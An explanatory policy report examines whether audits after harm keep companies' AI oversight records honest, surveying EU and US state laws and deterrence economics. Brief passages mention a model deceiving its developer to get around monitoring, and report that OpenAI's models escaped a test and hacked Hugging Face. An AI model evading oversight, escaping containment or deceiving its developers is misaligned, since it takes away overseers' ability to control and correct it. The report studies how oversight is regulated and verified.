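# Whether after-the-fact audits keep AI oversight records honest

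## What AI rules ask companies to record, and when anyone looks

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly require companies to record how they supervise their systems. A company usually writes and stores these records itself, and an outsider may read them years later or not at all. Regulators cannot watch every AI system as it runs, so lawmakers treat the records as evidence of what people did. Much of the pressure to keep the records accurate comes from the prospect that somebody will eventually check them.

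Suppose a bank uses an AI system to score loan applicants. The system recommends a refusal, and the bank's file states that a trained employee reviewed and approved the recommendation. This is an oversight claim, a statement that a person or team supervised, tested, monitored or could stop an AI system. The claim is based on a log, a record of events or decisions that an organisation, or its software, keeps about the organisation's own conduct. The log for this loan might contain the application number, the model version, the score, the employee's user name and the time when someone using that name clicked "approve".

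The log would not show whether the employee read the file, understood the score, or felt free to overrule it, or whether the bank expected 300 approvals a shift. The entry would be the same whether the employee thought for ten minutes or clicked without looking. Many logs also don't record when the employee opened the file. If this one did, a gap of eight seconds before the click would give an inspector a clue that the review was rushed.

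AI developers make similar claims about testing. When a developer says it monitored a test environment, its log may contain network traffic and a list of alerts. An empty list could mean that nothing went wrong, that the monitoring tool covered only half the connections, or that somebody had switched the tool off.

A record is unverifiable if an inspector is as likely to judge it false when it is true as when it is false. Suppose an inspector examines 200 loan approvals, 100 careful and 100 blind clicks, and judges 20 of each to be false. The inspector has correctly identified 20 blind clicks, but the verdicts carry no information because a record judged false is no more likely to be a blind click than any other record. Whether a record is unverifiable depends partly on what the inspector can check. An inspector who can interview the employee or compare the log with the bank's staffing rota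 may be able to distinguish approvals that look identical on the screen.

Inspections also differ in what triggers them. A reactive audit is an outside inspection of records that starts only after harm, a complaint or a press report. In a random audit, inspectors choose the target by chance, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

The laws differ on who holds a record before an inspection. A company with a duty to publish puts the record on its website, where journalists, rivals and its own staff can compare it with what they know. A company with a duty to file sends it to a government office, which may keep it confidential. A company with only a duty to keep the record holds it until someone with legal authority demands it.

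### High-risk systems in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies its main logging duties to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. The Act divides these duties between providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and deployers, who use it.

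Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and monitor the system in use. The article does not specify exactly what the logs must contain, except for systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. Those systems must log the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result.

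Article 14, on human oversight, is mostly a rule about design. The provider must build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, overrule it and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires the log to show that the person on duty exercised any judgement in a particular case. The closest requirement is for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Their names in the log would help an inspector find and question them, but would not show how carefully either of them checked the match.

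Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26) must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different term. Six months is short for some harms. If a rejected job applicant learns of a discriminatory pattern a year later and prompts an inspection, the employer may already have deleted the logs, perhaps lawfully.

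No outside body routinely receives these logs. National market surveillance authorities, which police product safety, can obtain them from a provider through a reasoned request. They can act before anyone is injured, since EU product law also has them check documents and samples on their own initiative. For most of the listed uses, however, the provider certifies its own compliance before sale, without an outside examiner. Providers must report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. The maximum fine for breaching the duties described here is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For giving authorities incorrect or misleading information, it is €7.5 million or 1%.

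These duties start on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, set both dates. The duties for the listed uses were originally due to start on August 2, 2026.

### General-purpose models in the European Union

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and agents, already apply. Developers of these models must keep technical documentation, including how they trained and tested the model, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce severe risks, and must document and report serious incidents.

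Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, restrict the model's sale, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a developer for supplying misleading information in reply to a request. The Commission does not have to show that harm has occurred, and it may evaluate a model because the documents it received did not settle whether the developer complied. But it chooses which companies to examine, and a company that attracts no attention may never get a request.

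### California

Three American states have passed laws on the most powerful AI models. Dunne (2026) says the laws appear coordinated, with California requiring transparency, New York adding an oversight office and Illinois adding audits. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, bills in Michigan and Massachusetts are also part of an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks.

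The three laws share most of their vocabulary. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, have the heaviest duties. The laws concern catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control.

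The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, came first, taking effect on January 1, 2026. It requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework that sets out how the company assesses severe risks and what it will do about them. The framework must cover ten topics, one of which is risk from the company's internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. With each new model, the company must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part.

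The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company specifies. It must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from disclosure under California's public records law. From 2027, the office will produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents.

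California's SB 53 imposes only a narrow duty to keep records. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a company may black out trade secrets and security details in the documents it publishes, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted information for five years. SB 53 does not impose a general duty to preserve the test results, monitoring logs or internal messages that the published summaries are based on.

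The same section bans materially false or misleading statements. For every frontier developer, the ban covers statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. For large developers, it also covers statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt. So the state would need to prove more than that a claim such as "we monitored all internal use" was untrue, because the company could answer that its staff believed the claim and had reason to. The case would then depend on what those people knew at the time, and much of the evidence would be in records that SB 53 does not require the company to keep.

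The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets the penalty at up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. A large developer can face it for failing to publish or send a required document, making a banned statement, failing to report an incident or failing to comply with its own framework. The clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, so a smaller developer that makes a false statement breaks the law without facing this penalty. Even for the smallest company in the "large" class, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, though a case could involve several violations. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) listed the same main duties and penalty ceiling as being in force in July 2026.

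By September 2025, the bill's sponsors had made several concessions to opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and added the good-faith exemption. They also limited some categories of critical safety incident to events that actually cause harm.

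An incident report is one of the few things that can lead the state to examine a particular record, so the definition of an incident matters. Under California's SB 53 as enacted, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts without any injury, but only if this happens outside tests designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked California to strengthen it, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

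### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed a negotiated amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the law close to California's. It adopted the same revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

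Large developers in New York must publish their safety protocols. They must also submit summaries of their internal-use risk assessments every three months or on a schedule agreed with the regulator. They must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the reports are confidential, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that they may meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard, if the regulator has approved one.

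The larger difference is that New York will have a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law and share enforcement with the Attorney General, according to Davis Polk. Developers must file disclosure statements with this office and help fund it, according to BillTrack50's summary of the amendment. A permanent staff with its own budget is more likely to notice a gap between two quarterly summaries than an emergency agency with many other jobs, although its review still starts from what the company sends.

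Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, and which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to mandate independent safety audits. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, advocates had sought audits in California and New York too, but neither state's final law included them.

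Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large frontier developer must hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with the rules on frameworks, model reports, filings and false statements. The audit duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, if that is later. The duty to have a safety framework, which is one of the things the auditor will have to examine, also starts on January 1, 2028. The auditor must have access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of published documents. The audit report must state whether the company "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls.

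The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The company may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Officials who request the report also receive it subject to redactions. The company keeps the full version while a model is deployed and for five years afterward.

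The audit takes place every year whether or not anything has gone wrong, and the company knows in advance who will conduct it and roughly when, so it is neither reactive nor random. Illinois's law otherwise resembles those of the other states. It requires incident reports within 72 hours and bans false statements, with the same good-faith exemption. Violations, including skipping the audit, carry penalties of up to $1 million for the first and up to $3 million for each later one.

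| Rule | Applies from | What outsiders receive without asking | What opens the underlying records | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2, 2027 (listed uses); August 2, 2028 (regulated products) | Serious-incident reports | A request or check by a national authority | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2, 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2, 2026 | A public summary of training content; serious-incident reports for the most capable models | A Commission request or evaluation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
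| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Public framework and model reports; confidential risk summaries and incident reports | An investigation by the Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Public safety protocols; confidential risk summaries and incident reports | An investigation by the new office or the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million |
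| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | The yearly audit; an investigation by the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Where "inspected only after harm" is accurate

As a description of the logs beneath SB 53's published documents, "inspected only after harm" is nearly right. No clause in the statute sends an official to look at them on a schedule or at random, and none requires the company to hand them over with its summaries. Something has to arouse suspicion first. That something need not be harm, however. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General, and a tip of that kind could start an inspection before anyone is hurt. (The sponsors removed contractors from this protection during the negotiations.)

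The description fits the EU's high-risk logs less well, because national authorities may request them without an incident. Much will depend on how often they do so, and there will be no record of that until the duties begin. The description is wrong about the Commission's powers over general-purpose models and will be wrong about Illinois from 2028.

Somebody can read anything a company publishes or files from the first day, but early readers mostly see the company's claim about oversight and not the log. Suppose a company's quarterly summary states that staff monitored its internal AI agents continuously and found no serious problem. An official in Sacramento can check that the summary arrived on time and agrees with the previous one, but cannot tell from it whether anyone was monitoring the agents. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) makes a similar distinction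 between earlier laws that rely on developers' own documents and self-reported compliance and the Illinois requirement that a third party verify them.

### The dispute over "trust but verify"

In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued that the law holds companies to their own commitments but provides no systematic way to verify that they keep them. Enforcement would have to depend on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions of the California Attorney General", and would probably reach only fairly egregious cases. ARI added that SB 53 sets no minimum for the commitments. A company could honestly publish a framework that promises almost nothing, or drop an inconvenient promise by publishing a new version.

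Defenders of the law describe its approach as "trust but verify". The phrase comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from Senator Scott Wiener, applied it to SB 53 in July 2025, before the bill lost its audit clause.

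*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, gives the fullest defence of SB 53's approach. It argues that AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench bad practices, but that waiting for better evidence leaves the public exposed. Because the companies hold much of the relevant expertise, SB 53 relies on them to design their own risk management and to disclose the evidence behind it. According to the report, government bodies have the power to verify the companies' claims, and the accumulated evidence will inform later laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

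This is a good argument for beginning with disclosure, but a weaker answer to ARI. Evidence helps later lawmakers only if it is true, so the argument depends heavily on verification, and SB 53 provides little of it. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that companies send, and the Attorney General may sue, but the statute gives neither of them routine access to the underlying records. ARI could also quote the California Report itself, which called independent verification mechanisms "necessary to validate industry claims". Ziosi and colleagues accept part of the point, writing that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

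## When a later inspection makes honesty the cheaper choice

Under a law such as California's SB 53, a company that skips oversight but claims to have done it saves money immediately. It faces a penalty only if someone later checks the underlying record and finds the claim false. Economists have studied this kind of gamble since the 1960s, mainly in crime and tax evasion. Their methods give a rough estimate of how large the penalty must be to make oversight the cheaper choice.

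### Lessons from crime and tax evasion

In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. On this view, offenders have much the same motives as everyone else but stand to gain and lose different amounts. If they are risk-neutral, caring only about the average outcome, a 1% chance of a $1 million fine deters them as much as a 10% chance of a $100,000 fine.

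Catching offenders costs money, while collecting a larger fine costs almost nothing. So if offenders are risk-neutral, a government can cut the chance of conviction nearly to zero, raise the punishment to match, and get the same deterrence for less money. Similar reasoning could support a law under which officials rarely inspect a company's records, provided the penalties were enormous. However, Becker noted that people with judicial experience generally thought the chance of punishment mattered more than its severity. In his model, that would mean offenders enjoy risk, and rare, heavy punishments would deter them less than frequent, lighter ones with the same average.

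In *An Evasive Topic*, Agnar Sandmo restates a model of tax evasion that he and Michael Allingham published in 1972. A taxpayer pays tax for certain on the income they report and gambles on the rest. If the tax rate is t, the penalty rate on hidden income is θ and the chance of discovery is p, each hidden dollar saves t and costs pθ on average. The taxpayer will hide at least some income whenever t is greater than pθ. In Sandmo's example the penalty rate is twice the tax rate, so people evade unless the chance of discovery is at least one half. Realistic audit rates are well below 10%, which implies that nearly everyone should cheat. Sandmo accepts that this looks wrong and offers several explanations, including that taxpayers act on the chance of discovery they perceive, which may be much higher than the true one.

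The tax model needs two changes before it fits oversight records. The first is to separate the audit probability (the chance that an outsider opens a given record) from the detection probability (the chance that the inspector then recognises a false record as false). As Sandmo points out, the model treats an audit that finds something as equivalent to a conviction. But an audit may also find nothing, and Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010) note in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* that the chance of detection is typically lower than the chance of an audit. The second change is to account for timing. A reactive audit follows harm, so a company that does the oversight lowers its own chance of an inspection.

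### The price of a false record

The calculation below uses seven quantities. The values are illustrative and do not come from data about any company.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| c | What the company saves by skipping oversight | $5 million |
| h₁ | Chance of harm without oversight | 2% |
| h₀ | Chance of harm with oversight | 1% |
| a | Chance that an outsider opens the record after harm | 50% |
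| d | Chance that the inspector judges a false record false | 30% |
| f | Chance that the inspector judges a true record false | 0% |
| S | Sanction: everything the company loses if the inspector judges its record false, including fines, lost permissions and reputation | To be calculated |

Suppose a company skips the oversight and records that it took place. It suffers the sanction only if harm occurs, an outsider opens the record and the inspector judges it false. Its expected loss is h₁ × a × d × S. A company that does the oversight and records it truthfully spends c. It also runs some risk of a wrongful sanction, which costs h₀ × a × f × S on average. Doing the oversight is cheaper when

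c < a × S × (h₁ × d − h₀ × f).

With the values in the table, the chance that a false record leads to a sanction is 2% × 50% × 30%, or 0.3%. The sanction must therefore be about $1.67 billion to outweigh a saving of $5 million. If the law caps the sanction at $1 million and the company faces no other loss, the expected cost of a false record is $3,000. The sanction then deters only companies that would save less than $3,000.

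Better inspection would help only up to a point. Even if officials opened every record after harm and recognised every false one, the sanction would still have to be $250 million, because 98 of every 100 companies that skipped oversight would have no accident and so no inspection.

The formula includes only the effect of inspecting the record, but companies have other reasons to be careful. An accident may bring lawsuits and drive away customers whatever the log contains. If those losses came to $200 million, halving the chance of an accident would be worth $2 million to the company. The threat of a sanction for a false record would then need to cover only the remaining $3 million, but that would still require a sanction of $1 billion. The company's beliefs also matter, as they do for Sandmo's taxpayers. Ignoring those other losses, if a company mistakenly thought inspectors recognised 90%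 of false records, a sanction of about $556 million would be enough to make it do the oversight.

### When true and false records look the same

So far we have assumed that the inspector never condemns a true record. But when careful and careless reviews leave the same evidence, as with the bank's loan approvals, an inspector will sometimes condemn a careful review. These mistakes, f, reduce the benefit of doing the work.

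In the formula, an unverifiable record is one for which f equals d. The condition for oversight to pay then becomes

c < a × d × S × (h₁ − h₀).

Every company that has an accident now faces the same 15% chance of a sanction (50% × 30%), whether or not it did what its log states. The sanction becomes a penalty for having an accident. That still gives companies some reason to supervise their systems, because supervision halves the chance of an accident, but the necessary sanction doubles to about $3.33 billion. At that level, an honest company spends $5 million on oversight and loses another $5 million, on average, to wrongful sanctions.

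If inspectors are even less accurate, no sanction is large enough to make honesty the better choice. Suppose they judge 30% of false records and 60% of true ones to be false, perhaps because careful teams write long, candid logs that give a critic more to object to. Careful companies have half as many accidents but are sanctioned twice as often after each one, so their expected sanction is the same as that of careless companies.

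Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) describe the standard view in legal scholarship that convicting an innocent person weakens deterrence as much as acquitting a guilty one. Lando, a professor of law and economics, thinks this is wrong where a court convicts the wrong person and only partly right where it misjudges what the defendant did. In Lando's example, if a person considers robbing a bank but decides against it, there is no robbery to investigate and so no risk of a wrongful conviction for it.

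Oversight records fall between these positions. The inspector's error concerns the company's own conduct, so it weakens deterrence, but the effect is limited because a careful company has fewer accidents and therefore faces fewer inspections. In the example, a one-point rise in the percentage of wrongful condemnations weakens deterrence half as much as a one-point drop in the percentage of false records caught. If oversight prevented every accident, h₀ would be zero and wrongful condemnations would not matter, as in Lando's bank.

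### Doing the oversight and admitting that nobody did it

The formula compares a company that does the oversight with one that skips it and lies. A company can also skip it and honestly leave a gap in the record. Economists study choices like this as self-reporting, which *Law, Public Enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) surveys as one of the extensions of enforcement theory.

Let G be the penalty for an admitted gap, S the sanction for a detected false entry, and d the chance that an inspector who opens the record recognises a false entry. Assume that the inspector always penalises an admitted gap. Once an inspector opens the record, the expected penalty for a false entry is d × S, which is lower than the penalty for admitting the gap whenever d × S is less than G. If inspectors recognise 30% of false records, S has to be more than 3.3 times G before admitting the gap is the better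 choice.

California's SB 53 sets the same maximum fine, $1 million, for making a false statement and for breaking one's own safety framework. Suppose a developer promised in its framework to monitor a system but didn't. If it admits this, it faces a fine of up to $1 million. If it lies, is caught, and a court imposes the maximum for both violations, it loses $2 million. With a 30% chance of detection, the expected loss from lying is $600,000, so lying is still cheaper.

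More frequent inspections would not, by themselves, make admitting a gap in oversight cheaper than hiding it with a false entry. The company pays for either only if there is an accident and somebody opens the record, so doubling the number of records that officials open doubles the expected cost of both. More frequent inspections can still persuade a company to do the oversight.

A regulator could make records more accurate by setting a low penalty for gaps, which would encourage companies to admit them, but companies might then skip the oversight and confess. To prevent that in the example, the penalty for a gap must be at least $500 million, because only one in 100 careless companies has an accident and then an inspection. The penalty for a false entry must then exceed $1.67 billion, or companies that skip the oversight will prefer to lie.

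The risk of admitting a gap also depends on where the company admits it. A gap in an internal log brings no penalty unless somebody opens the log, but a gap reported in a filing to the state may bring one at once. In the example, a false filing leads to a sanction only 0.3% of the time. If a truthful admission in the same filing always led to a penalty, the sanction for lying would have to be more than 333 times as large as that penalty to make the admission worthwhile.

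When records can't be verified, a large sanction for lying can lead careful companies to report gaps that never existed. Companies that did the oversight are as likely to lose S as those that did not, so they are better off admitting a gap if doing so loses them less than the expected sanction. A sanction large enough to make careless companies confess would make careful ones confess too, and the inspector would again learn nothing from the record.

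### Why sanctions cannot rise without limit

Becker's cheap policy of rare inspections and huge penalties works only if offenders can pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed people and firms that may cause more damage than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000, because that is the most they can lose. Shavell also describes an electric utility with $100 million that may build a nuclear plant and spend too little on safety, even though an accident could cause billions of dollars in losses.

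The same applies to a company with $800 million in assets that saves $5 million by skipping oversight. However large a fine the law allows, the company cannot lose more than $800 million, and a 0.3% chance of losing all of it costs $2.4 million on average, less than the company saves. Fines based on turnover have a similar limit. The European Union caps fines for general-purpose models at 3% of turnover, so a fine can reach $1.67 billion only if the company's turnover is at least about $56 billion.

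Shavell found that the problem is milder under negligence rules than under strict liability. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, so taking care only lowers the chance of having to pay. Under negligence, a company that took proper care pays nothing, which is a stronger incentive and can persuade even a company whose assets are smaller than the harm it might cause.

An accurate oversight record could protect a company from liability after an accident, but only if inspectors can recognise it as accurate. If inspectors never condemn a true record, a careful company pays nothing after an accident, as under negligence. If they can't verify the record, a careful company pays as often as a careless one, as under strict liability. This is why the sanction needed for deterrence doubled from $1.67 billion to $3.33 billion. Companies with limited assets are therefore hardest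 to deter when inspectors have the most trouble judging their records.

Governments can require companies to hold more assets or buy liability insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) argues that such rules may improve decisions about risk, but may also keep some parties with few assets out of worthwhile activities. Compulsory insurance tends to encourage care when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and to discourage it otherwise. The earlier article gives an example close to human oversight. If an insurer cannot tell how well a utility trains its nuclear operators, the utility has less reason to train them once it is insured. An insurer could check fairly easily that an AI company had installed monitoring software, but would find it much harder to tell whether the people watching the alerts were paying attention.

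Becker also mentions that judges or juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very high. Suppose lawmakers tripled the sanction from $1.67 billion to $5 billion, and officials then demanded so much more proof that they condemned 10% of false records instead of 30%. The expected penalty after an inspection would still be $500 million.

### A model of penalties for failed human oversight

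*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) applies the limits on assets and on what courts will enforce to the human oversight that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires. Andreas Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, studies promises in private contracts, not public fines, but regulators, like customers, can't easily see whether a human reviewer can catch an AI system's mistakes. They can see that the provider assigned and trained someone, which is weak evidence of ability. Bauer cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, caused 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. A log of those diagnoses could truthfully show that a clinician had reviewed every scan, including the ones misdiagnosed because of automation bias.

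In Bauer's model, a provider proves that its oversight works by promising to pay the customer if it fails. The promise has to meet three conditions:

- It must be at least as large as the value of the work divided by the chance of proving a failure, so that the customer is compensated on average.
- It must not exceed the money the provider can actually pay.
- It must not exceed what a court will enforce.

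For example, Bauer assumes that a customer can prove 85% of failures in a fixed-price software project if the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the AI system's. If the reviewer relies on the same underlying AI model as the system under review, both may miss the same errors. If that cuts the chance of proof by 40%, the customer can prove only 51% of failures. For work worth $1 million, the provider then has to promise at least $1.96 million ($1 million divided by 0.51). Sanctions for false records get large in the same way, since calculating them also involves dividing by a small chance of proof.

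The new part of the model is about what courts will enforce. Since a 2015 Supreme Court ruling, a contract in England can set a payment larger than the customer's loss if the payment is not out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that courts would accept working human oversight as such an interest only where promises of such payments help customers identify capable providers. The promises do that only if both sides expect courts to enforce large enough sums. The expectation that courts will enforce them can therefore be self-fulfilling, and so can the expectation that they won't.

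Bauer's main estimate of the tipping point for England is 1.77 times the customer's loss. The enforceable amount moves towards four times the loss if companies expect courts to enforce more than that, and falls back to the loss itself if they expect less. At the lower level, no promise can prove that oversight works, because customers can never be certain of proving a failure. American contract law compares agreed damages with the actual or anticipated loss and has no test of legitimate interest, so in the model the United States is always at the lower level.

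A shortage of insurance can also cause the enforceable amount to collapse in the English courts. In January 2026, insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI, which reduced the money available to back providers' promises. In the model, the collapse happens if that money stays below 1.77 times the value of the work for long enough that courts stop seeing promises that work. Restoring the insurance later does not reverse the collapse.

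Bauer used the proof assistant Lean to check the part of the mathematics behind this irreversibility. The legal assumption is much less secure. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised human oversight as a legitimate interest, and a single ruling against it would put that country in the same position as the United States. The figures are calibrated from legal sources and assumed values, not estimated from data, and other plausible choices move the tipping point to between about 1.6 and 2.2. Companies may also be able to avoid the rule on penalties by writing the promise as a price adjustment, so that a low ceiling would mean only extra drafting. The model is better evidence that hard-to-prove oversight requires large penalties than of where any court will set the limit.

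### People lie less than the arithmetic predicts

All these calculations assume that a company will lie whenever lying is cheaper. Experiments with individuals give good reason to doubt this. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combines 90 studies with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. In a typical study, a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and receives more money for reporting a higher one. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but researchers can compare the group's reports with the results expected if everyone were honest.

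Participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, whereas people who cared only about money would all have reported the highest number. When the top payment was $1, honest reports would have earned about 50 cents on average, and participants took home about 62 cents. The size of the reward, which ranged from a few cents to $50, made little difference. People also didn't learn to lie more when they repeated the task.

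Abeler and colleagues then ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why. In one, participants in Nottingham drew a number from one to ten and were supposed to take that many £1 coins from an envelope. Some drew a chip in private, while others drew on a computer that recorded the true number. The researchers could not link either group's choices to names, so nobody risked punishment. People still exaggerated significantly less when the computer had recorded their number. In another experiment, raising the share of high-paying draws from 10% to 60% increased the share of people who lied upward by almost 30 percentage points. A high report is less suspicious when high draws are common. Of the explanations the researchers tested, only those combining a wish to be honest with a wish to appear honest fitted all the results.

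This is encouraging for some oversight records. An employee who has to state whether they read a particular file may tell the truth even if nobody is likely to check. The Nottingham result also suggests that automatic logs could make people more honest before any inspector opens them, if people know the logs contain the true answer. Sandmo adds a similar preference to the tax model as a "conscience tax", the discomfort people feel when they cheat, whether or not anyone catches them. The same term could go into the formula for oversight. A company would then lie only if the saving exceeded the expected sanction plus the discomfort of lying.

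For a company that saves $5 million and faces a maximum sanction of $1 million, however, that discomfort would have to be worth nearly $5 million to keep the company honest. In the experiments, behaviour barely changed as rewards rose to $50, the largest amount tested, but $5 million is 100,000 times as much.

A company also differs from a person privately reporting a die roll because the person who signs an oversight claim may not be the one who skipped the work, and managers can choose who signs. Abeler and colleagues warn that any system that relies on voluntary honesty has to withstand participants who act purely for gain, including those who seek out the opportunity. They also note that their participants had to report a single number, which left no room for omission or vagueness. Company records leave ample room for both. An engineer might write that the monitoring tool covered half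 the connections, a manager might shorten this to "monitoring was in place", and whoever writes the published summary might say that the company monitors its systems. All three could feel they had been honest even though the reader would be misled.

However, a plain lie about a large programme may need many employees to cooperate, and any of them could refuse or tell a regulator. The experiments therefore give more reason to trust specific factual entries by the people who did the work than broad claims that a company assembles from them.

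Tax returns offer a test with real money and penalties. People evade less tax than the standard model predicts. Kleven and colleagues argue that this is because most taxpayers have little opportunity to cheat, though honesty is another possible explanation.

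## What happens to honesty when the chance of a tax audit rises

Tax provides the best-measured test of whether people report more honestly when an inspection becomes more likely. Millions of people file similar statements of their income every year, with money at stake, and a tax agency can choose at random whom to audit or warn. If those chosen then declare more income than everyone else, the audit or warning is very probably the reason.

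### The Danish experiment

Kleven and colleagues' experiment with the Danish tax agency covered about 42,800 taxpayers, including nearly 17,800 self-employed people. In 2007 the agency audited about half of them without warning and without telling them they were part of a study. Inspectors checked every item on each return, which took up 21% of the agency's audit resources that year. The agency did not audit the other half, even when its computers flagged a suspicious return.

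The inspectors found undeclared income and unjustified deductions worth about 1.8% of the net income people had reported. Evasion depended far more on third-party reporting, where an employer, bank or other outsider sends the agency the same information as the taxpayer, than on anything else in the experiment. Self-reported income, such as the takings of a small business, which only the taxpayer tells the agency about, made up 5% of the total but accounted for 87% of the evasion. The amount people hid equalled about 37% of the self-reported income on their returns, compared with only 0.3% for income covered by third-party reporting.

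The 37% is high partly because self-reported deductions cancel out about half of self-reported income, so the researchers divided the evasion by a fairly small net amount. For positive items alone, such as business income, the rate was 15.8%. Both figures also include only the evasion that inspectors could find, and they may find no trace of a cash payment that nobody wrote down. When the American tax agency estimated total evasion, it multiplied what its auditors had detected by 3.28, though Kleven and colleagues consider that factor very imprecise. Audits of oversight records would likewise count only the dishonesty that auditors could find.

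The audits also led people to declare more income the following year. People in the audited group increased their reported net income by 2,554 kroner (about $490) more than the others did, which was 45% of the average amount inspectors had added to their returns. About nine-tenths of the extra income was self-reported, and the audits had no measurable effect on income reported by third parties. Kleven and colleagues concluded that an audit makes people think they are more likely to get caught next time.

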